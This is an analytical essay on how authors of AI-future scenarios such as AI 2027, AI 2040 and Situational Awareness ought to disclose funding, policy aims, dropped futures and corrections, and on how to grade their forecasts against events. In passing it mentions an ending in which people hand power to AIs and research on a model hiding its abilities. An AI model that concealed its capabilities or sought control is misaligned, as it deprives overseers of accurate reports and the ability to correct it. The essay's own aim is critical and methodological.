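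Authors should briefly describe the futures they considered and dropped, and explain why they dropped them. The AI Futures Project says it explored many other branches while writing *AI 2027*, but the scenario doesn't describe them. Readers learned of the abandoned slowdown drafts only 16 months later, from Lifland's interview. Describing dropped futures takes some time, and authors may be embarrassed by weak drafts.

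Scenario authors should list the policies they favour, including any that the scenario doesn't mention. This helps readers see which way a slant would probably run, though it can also make a forecast look partisan to people who dislike the policy. Scenarios written by officials can be slanted too, because officials may find it awkward to describe futures in which their own department's programmes have failed. *AI Scenarios 2030*, for example, had staff on its team from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for much of Britain's AI policy.

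Funding, investments and employment need the most detail. The *Funders* page of the research group Epoch AI is a good model. It lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its month and amount, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch had earlier apologised for late disclosure. Some mathematicians who wrote problems for its FrontierMath test found out only in December 2024 that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to much of it.

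An author with investments can profit from being believed, whether or not the forecast is right. If he owns $1 million of shares in a chip company and his scenario raises the price by 2%, he gains $20,000. But the shares also suggest that he believes what he says. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a useful signal for forecasting because investors have their own money at stake. Readers can weigh both interpretations only if they know about the shares.

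Authors and donors give up some privacy when their financial interests are disclosed. Authors could report their holdings in broad ranges. A project can also keep a donor's name private and still say whether the donor has large investments in AI.

Scenario authors should summarise the main criticisms they rejected, because readers learn little from a list of reviewers without their objections. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page for *AI 2027* thanks about 80 people by name, including Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about claims that AGI is near, but readers can't tell from the list what he disagreed with. Authors should let reviewers stay anonymous so that they still speak freely, although names do help readers notice overlaps. For example, the economist Anton Korinek advised on both *AI Scenarios 2030* and *AI 2027*, and the RAND report thanks Daniel Kokotajlo. These overlaps are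 not a fault, but they mean that any agreement among the three documents is not fully independent.

Publicity plans show whom the authors hope to influence. On a fundraising page in 2025, the AI Futures Project described plans to run exercises for senior officials in Washington, meet members of Congress, and perhaps write an "endorsed" ending to *AI 2027* with a policy playbook for the US executive branch. These are normal activities for a policy group, but someone who read only the scenario would have learned about few of them. A sentence about the intended audience is enough, so authors don't have to publish a timetable that opponents could exploit.

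Finally, authors should date their corrections and keep the old wording or figure visible. The note that the AI Futures Project added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 is a good example because it is dated and appears in the main text. Admissions in comment threads are much easier to miss. In a reply on the Alignment Forum, a member of the AI Futures Project agreed that it may be very hard to make AIs philosophically competent, and wished the team had thought and written about this more carefully. Since *AI 2040* ends with people handing power to AIs, this point should be in the scenario itself. Keeping a scenario corrected takes years of work, so authors could say at the start how long they will do it.

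### What belongs on the first page

The first page should state whatever would change how a busy reader uses the scenario: the purpose, the favoured policies, the probabilities of the endings, the most important assumption, any large financial interest and the date of the last correction. A major disagreement among reviewers may belong there too.

Authors can put full lists of assumptions, donors, reviewers, discarded futures and changes in a supplement, but they have to label forecasts and recommendations where they appear in the text. The supplement can also expand on facts that belong on the first page, but it should not be the only place to find them, as the AI Futures Project learned from its footnote about medians.

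### Four works against the standard

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays totaling about 165 pages. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", that AI would then rapidly automate AI research, and that the US government would eventually lead a national project to build superintelligence. Larsen lists the essays among proposals for handling advanced AI, but they also tell a connected story about the future, and they have been very influential.

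| Item | *AI Scenarios 2030* | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040* | *Situational Awareness* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stress-testing, not prediction | Accurate forecast, not recommendation | Mainly recommendation | Forecast and call to action, with no clear label |
| Forecast, assumption or recommendation | Some findings read like forecasts | Explained at the branch point | General rule at the start, more in a supplement | One chapter calls its main claim descriptive |
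| Probabilities | Outside its scope | None beside the two endings | Odds for rival plans in a supplement | Mostly words for outcomes |
| Key assumptions | Limitations section and annex | Supplements and closing note | Supplement | Argued in the essays |
| Dropped futures | Method given, combinations not listed | Mentioned, not described | Rival plans in less detail | Discusses a possible slowdown |
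| Favoured policies | "Not a statement of policy" | Prefers slowdown, promises more later | Plan A | Secure labs, government-led project |
| Money and jobs | Staff and reviewers' employers | Past jobs, no funders on *About Us* page | Main fund on group's website, one major donor unnamed | OpenAI job in the essays, fund announced elsewhere |
| Reviewers and dissent | 16 outside experts | About 80 names | Replies to critics after launch | Thanks several people by name |
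| Publicity | Briefings and workshops | Fundraising page | Aimed at US policymakers | None stated |
| Corrections | Annex compares old and new sets | Dated note, November 2025 | Concessions in comments and posts | Still dated June 2024 |

All four omit something important that readers have to look for elsewhere. The Government Office for Science comes closest to the standard on method and reviewers. It names its outside experts and their employers, including Google DeepMind and IBM, so readers can see that some work for companies with an interest in the subject. It also describes what it changed after peer review, but that list needs a correction because the annex gives Slow Burn a new access score of 2, while the scenario itself has 3.

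The AI Futures Project has become more open about its funding. When *AI 2027* came out, its page about the AI Futures Project listed the authors' earlier jobs and disclosed that the chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, also helped manage an AI venture fund, but it named no funders. An earlier version of the group's own website said only that it was funded by "charitable donations and grants". In September 2025, the group's fundraising page reported $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. The group now names that fund and "a major individual donor" as its main funders.

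Much of the fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. A slowdown would probably reduce the value of AI shares, so these investments seem an unlikely motive for recommending one. But readers can reach that conclusion only if somebody tells them about the investments.

The group was most open about its policy aims in *AI 2040*, though one of those aims is easier to find outside the scenario. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander explains that Kokotajlo sees the plan partly as a floor, so that when a politician proposes an AI policy, voters can ask whether it would lead to an outcome as good as Plan A's. Alexander's explanation of this intended use is clear and would have fitted well on the scenario's first page.

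Aschenbrenner's case shows why the timing and placement of a disclosure matter. He discussed his plans for an AGI investment fund in a long podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, released as the essays came out. The author page on the essays' website also names the firm's first backers, who include Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. He did not hide the fund, but the essays open with a note about his former job at OpenAI that doesn't mention it, and people who downloaded the essays could easily have missed the disclosures elsewhere.

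According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the fund was managing more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025. It has invested in companies that supply chips, data centres and electricity, and the essays predict enormous spending on all three. He may have believed his forecast and invested accordingly, which would be a point in his favour, so the investments don't show that he wrote the essays to make money. Under the IPCC's rule, a vague idea of starting a fund one day would not have counted as an interest. A fund that already had backers is much more like a pending job application, and one sentence at the start of the essays could have disclosed it.

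### A model statement

Suppose the union publishes its insurance story under the title *On Hold*, with one ending in which Parliament rejects the law and another in which it passes. The first page could carry this statement:

> We are a trade union, and we wrote *On Hold* to win support for a legal right to speak to a person at an insurer. We recommend the law, and the effects we describe are forecasts. In one ending, Parliament rejects the law and AI errors delay 10,000 flood claims in 2029. In the other, Parliament passes it and the delays don't happen. We think such delays are 20% likely without the law and 12% likely with it, so the story exaggerates the law's likely effect. Our biggest assumption is that AI stays far cheaper than staff. We left out a future in which AI speeds up most claims. Our members' fees paid for this work, and the law would protect their jobs. One reviewer in four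 thought our estimates were too high. We last made corrections on 3 March 2027.

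## Checking a scenario against what happened

Anyone grading a scenario has to sort its claims first, because events can test only some of them. In January 2030, a reader could check the union's statement about *On Hold*. Suppose Parliament rejected the law and AI errors delayed 6,000 flood claims in 2029. The union had put the chance of 10,000 delayed claims at 20%, so its forecast did well, as far as one event can show. Its figure of 12% with the law can't be scored, because Parliament never passed the law. Events could not confirm its recommendation, whatever happened.

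### What can be scored

Dated claims in a forecast are the easiest to check, but a grader needs to know how likely the authors thought each one was. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to get the main points of *AI 2027* right and then filled in details it knew were improbable. He recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the story's AIs adopt, so if real AIs turn out to have different goals, that will be the outcome he thought more likely.

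An exploratory set needs a different test, which is whether it covered what happened. The Government Office for Science never said which of its five futures would come about, so marking four of them wrong makes no sense. Suppose the world of 2030 scores 5 for capability, 3 for access, 3 for security, 4 for adoption, 2 for labour displacement and 2 for cooperation. When the gaps on the six scales are added up, the nearest scenarios are Take-Off and Augmented Growth, each seven points away. Take-Off has far more job losses than this world, and Augmented Growth has weaker AI and much closer cooperation. The set would have missed a future with extremely capable AI and few job losses, and so would not have prompted departments to plan for it.

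Authors can also achieve coverage easily, by being vague or by describing what has already happened. The Centre for Future Generations gave April 2025 as the cutoff date for its scenarios' content, which helps a grader spot and set aside anything the team already knew.

A grader can score the odds *AI 2040* gives that governments will adopt Plan A, but can score its predictions about the plan's effects only if governments adopt the plan.

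### Endings that never happen

*AI 2027* has two endings, one for each way its committee could vote. Readers can check at most one of them against what happened, because if a real committee faces that choice, nobody will learn what the other vote would have led to. If no such vote takes place, they can't check either ending.

Looking at several cases only partly solves this. Parliament is most likely to pass the insurance law after a terrible winter for claims, so delays could be more common in countries with such a law than in countries without one, even if the law helps. Similarly, governments will probably slow AI down only after alarming evidence, so a bad outcome after a slowdown might be due more to the danger than to the policy.

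People can still test parts of a scenario's ending, starting with the premises that should hold before it happens. The main story of *AI 2027* assumes that the leading AIs no longer reason in English by 2027, and people can check that without waiting for a vote. Researchers can also test single mechanisms, such as whether random noise improves the work of a model that is hiding its abilities. Smaller versions of the decision to hold back an AI sometimes occur too. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes how Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, to roughly 40 organisations in April 2026. That is mild evidence that a company will hold back a dangerous product. It is much weaker evidence about whether a company would shut down an AI that was its best researcher when a rival was two months behind, and it is no evidence about whether the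 shutdown would save anyone.

### Kokotajlo's scenario of 2021

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It anticipated the rise of chatbots and training runs costing over $100 million. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that someone who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Alexander was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, and he was giving an overall impression rather than counting correct predictions.

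The story underestimated some developments and overestimated others. It had AIs matching expert humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. Overall, the forecasting was impressive for something written in 2021. But the story covered years in which AI improved fairly steadily, whereas *AI 2027* also has to get an intelligence explosion right. That is harder, so the earlier story's success is only modest evidence that *AI 2027* will be accurate.

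### How AI 2027 has done so far

The most important year in *AI 2027* has not begun, so every grade is provisional. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own team's scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative claims were on schedule. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, which means that something the scenario places 12 months after publication would take 16. The team's August regrading, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave 70–90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged.

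| Claim | *AI 2027* | Team's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among top US companies |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

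The SWE-bench prediction missed by a wide margin: the best score was 72% when the story came out, and by mid-2025 it had risen by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. But the last two rows matter more for policy. If several American companies are within two months of one another, a committee at one of them can't slow progress at the frontier by itself. China may also be a weaker reason to race if it has not yet concentrated its efforts.

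A single figure such as 65% also depends on how the graders combine the claims. Of the 15 quantitative predictions in the February grading, seven were about computing power. The AI Futures Project sensibly averaged within categories first, so that those seven would not dominate, and got 58–66%. Without that step, the score would have been more flattering, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84% across the 15 predictions.

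The August regrading is harder to compare with the earlier grading because the team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping them is reasonable for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but a record of accuracy should permanently count the SWE-bench claim as a miss. Some hits also deserve little credit. For example, the team says the story's description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true at publication.

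The authors' own forecasts could still be accurate even if the pace is below 100%. Alexander told readers in his introduction to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly about four times in five.

### What outsiders found

Outside graders have used looser methods. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put reality about one month behind the scenario and judged that every claim timed for August had essentially come true by the end of September. Those claims looked only about five months ahead, so a one-month delay implies progress at about 83% of the scenario's pace. Judging them all essentially true was also generous, since the best SWE-bench score was still only 81% at the end of the year.

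*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) follows 53 claims chosen by someone in Hamburg with no affiliation to the AI 2027 team. AI agents gather the evidence, and the tracker's owner approves each change of status. In April 2026 the tracker listed 14 claims as confirmed, three as ahead, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. The owner summarizes this as 27 of 53 confirmed, ahead or on track. But the scale has no category for claims that proved false, so a failed prediction can be rated no worse than "behind". The owner openly states that one aim of the tracker is to create a sense of urgency.

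Anyone grading a scenario has to decide which passage to compare an event with. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. The tracker matched this to Agent-2, an AI in the scenario's early 2027, and counted it as about a year early. FutureSearch compared it with a passage about Agent-1 in late 2025, which would make it a few months late.

FutureSearch helped write the original timeline forecast, so it is only partly an outsider. It admits in its review that there is no way to measure how many of a story's details were right, so it sets quotations from the story beside news reports instead. Some matches are loose. In the story, individual "AI safety sympathizers" lose influence inside OpenBrain in 2027, and FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's 2026 decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The resemblance is interesting, but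 a story with hundreds of details will resemble something in the news every month. FutureSearch's own forecast moved only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

### The team's forecasts since April 2025

By January 2026 the authors' median forecasts for AGI had moved later, to December 2030 for Kokotajlo and 2035 for Lifland. Their forecasts then moved earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

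The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. All six authors now expected an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They gave a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028.

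This fits with the August finding that reality was behind the scenario. The August grade was mostly based on how far AI had come, while the November one was based on how much AI was speeding up research. AI can be less advanced than the scenario predicted and still be speeding up research more than predicted.

The update also recorded a serious miss. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. If METR's estimate is right, the team was much too cautious, an error people don't usually expect from authors who warn about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of reaching the same milestone in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people should have changed their minds months before, based on what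 the companies were already saying.

Good forecasters revise their numbers, and these revisions went both ways, so readers could not have predicted the next one from the last. But in ten months Lifland moved from a median of 2035 to at least a 35% chance before 2028. Any single median from this group is therefore a view held at one time, and it may soon change.

The fairest test will be to score each dated version against the same outcome, although an error can improve a version's score. The timeline model of April 2025 had a bug that made superhuman coders in 2027 look more likely. If they do arrive that year, the model will score better with the bug than without it.

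### Do forecasters with strong policy views do worse?

The most direct evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) about threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The institute later scored the forecasts on questions that had been settled by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and people's accuracy on near-term questions had little relation to how worried they were about the long run.

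That study gives no sign that worried people forecast worse or better than others. It can't show who is right about extinction, because skill at predicting test scores in 2024 may not carry over to predicting the behaviour of superintelligence. The answers to many of the AI questions also depended on the same surprise, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

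Being worried is different from campaigning. The contestants had incentives to be accurate and no policy to promote with their answers. A study of advocacy would need to compare what the same people forecast privately, for a prize, with what they publish in support of a cause. A clear gap in accuracy between campaigners and others would not show that campaigning caused it, because people choose whether to campaign.

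Philip Tetlock's older study of 284 political experts fits the same pattern. Their accuracy depended very little on whether they were on the left or the right, or optimists or pessimists, and more on how they thought. Those who explained everything through one big idea did worse, and the least accurate were the extremists among them who made long-range forecasts about their own speciality. Anyone who writes a scenario about 2040 around a single cause therefore has reason to worry about its accuracy.

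Recent AI forecasts offer weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey meant to track a worldview close to that of *AI 2027*. Respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. People who simply exaggerated AI progress would have overestimated both.

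Sceptics also have views to defend. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus declared that AGI was not coming in 2027 and noted that even Kokotajlo by then doubted it would come this decade. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind again, and neither can claim to have been right until the end of 2027. Lunt (2025), who thought *AI 2027* was "way off", more usefully published a list of his own predictions for the end of 2027 in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Readers can hold him to these as firmly as they hold the people he was criticising. One prediction was that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself, and METR's estimate counts heavily against it.

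### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a research group publishes a probability, q, that spies will steal a leading company's AI model next year. Suppose also that the company spends more on security when the figure is higher, which makes the true probability 0.6 − 0.5q. If the group publishes 60%, which would have been right if nobody had read it, the risk falls to 30%. The only accurate forecast is the one that satisfies q = 0.6 − 0.5q, which is q = 0.4, or 40%.

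But the accurate forecast leaves the company less safe than a higher one would. Publishing 40% leaves a 40% risk of theft, while publishing 60% leaves 30% and publishing 100% leaves 10%. A group that wanted only to prevent the theft would therefore publish 100%. Even a group that cared only about its Brier score would raise its forecast slightly, to 42.5%, because alarming the company makes theft rarer and so easier to predict.

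Accuracy and influence do conflict here, at least the first time. A company that discovers the exaggeration will pay less attention to the next warning. The group could avoid much of the problem by publishing a conditional forecast, such as a 60% chance of theft if the company's security stays as it is. If the company then improved its security, the forecast would not be wrong, but no one could score it.

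In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues list the way forecasts shape what they predict as a limitation of current methods. They also recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, but for a different reason. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether any particular action would change that chance.

A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts more likely. Suppose that when the published forecast of an all-out race between America and China is q, the actual chance is 0.2 + 0.6q, because each government speeds up when it reads that the other probably will. The only accurate forecast is 50%. A grader would give that forecast full marks for calibration, although the chance would have been 20% without it.

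Critics have accused *AI 2027* of encouraging the race it warns about. Marcus argues that such stories give more power to the companies trying hardest to build AGI. The team denies wanting a self-fulfilling prophecy, and nobody has shown that the scenario changed a government's or a company's decision to race. Companies had strong commercial reasons to race anyway. But the scenario could encourage racing even if the team didn't intend it to, since an official can read a story about the dangers of racing and remember mainly that the other side is two months behind. It could make some readers more cautious and others more eager to race, and the outcome won't show how large either effect was.

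Conditions also determine whether a forecast that could affect its own outcome can be tested. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumed no catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies and no major disruption to supplies. The November update makes a similar assumption about slowdowns and then urges companies to pause. If they do, the forecast that AI will replace the best researchers in 2027 will be void rather than wrong. That is a fair way to forecast, but the forecasters could get the policy they want and never find out whether their dates were right.

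### A procedure for checking

Authors can avoid much of this trouble by publishing, alongside the scenario, a list of every claim they want readers to take as a forecast, with its probability, its deadline and the source that will settle it. Each entry should quote the sentence in the story it comes from, so that nobody can later match an event to whichever passage suits it best. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how much work a vague prediction leaves for others. It had to define what Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI would mean in practice, and work out what progress along the way should look like, before it could put the chance of the forecast coming true at about 6%.

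The list should include the key assumptions, even those that are hard to measure. For conditional claims, it should say what would count as meeting the condition and who will decide. Otherwise, if Congress passes a weak version of a proposed law, for example, the authors will be tempted to say the condition was met when things go well and wasn't met when they go badly. The authors should also choose the averaging method in advance.

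Scenario writers should then name a grader who did not work on the scenario and pay a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Outsiders have opinions too, so two graders who disagree about the policy would be better than one, and they could publish the claims they can't agree on. Graders should say what would change their verdicts, as *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does for Aschenbrenner's essays. It found three of his major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

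Fixed review dates stop authors from choosing a moment when their scenario looks accurate. *AI 2027*, for example, looked well behind schedule in February 2026 and, on one measure, ahead of it in November. The State of AI Report (2026) grades its predictions every year and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. These totals would be a better measure of its skill if each forecast had come with a probability, because a miss that was given a low probability may still have been a good forecast. But the report continues to list its misses, and a scenario's list should keep its expired claims too.

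Corrections should go wherever the original claim went. Lifland and Jurkovic put dated notes at the top of their timeline forecast, which helps anyone who opens that supplement. But most people encountered the forecast as the year in the scenario's title, so the authors should also report any change at the top of the scenario's front page, in the newsletter that announced it and in a message to the journalists who covered it. If they briefed officials on the old number, they should brief those officials on the new one.
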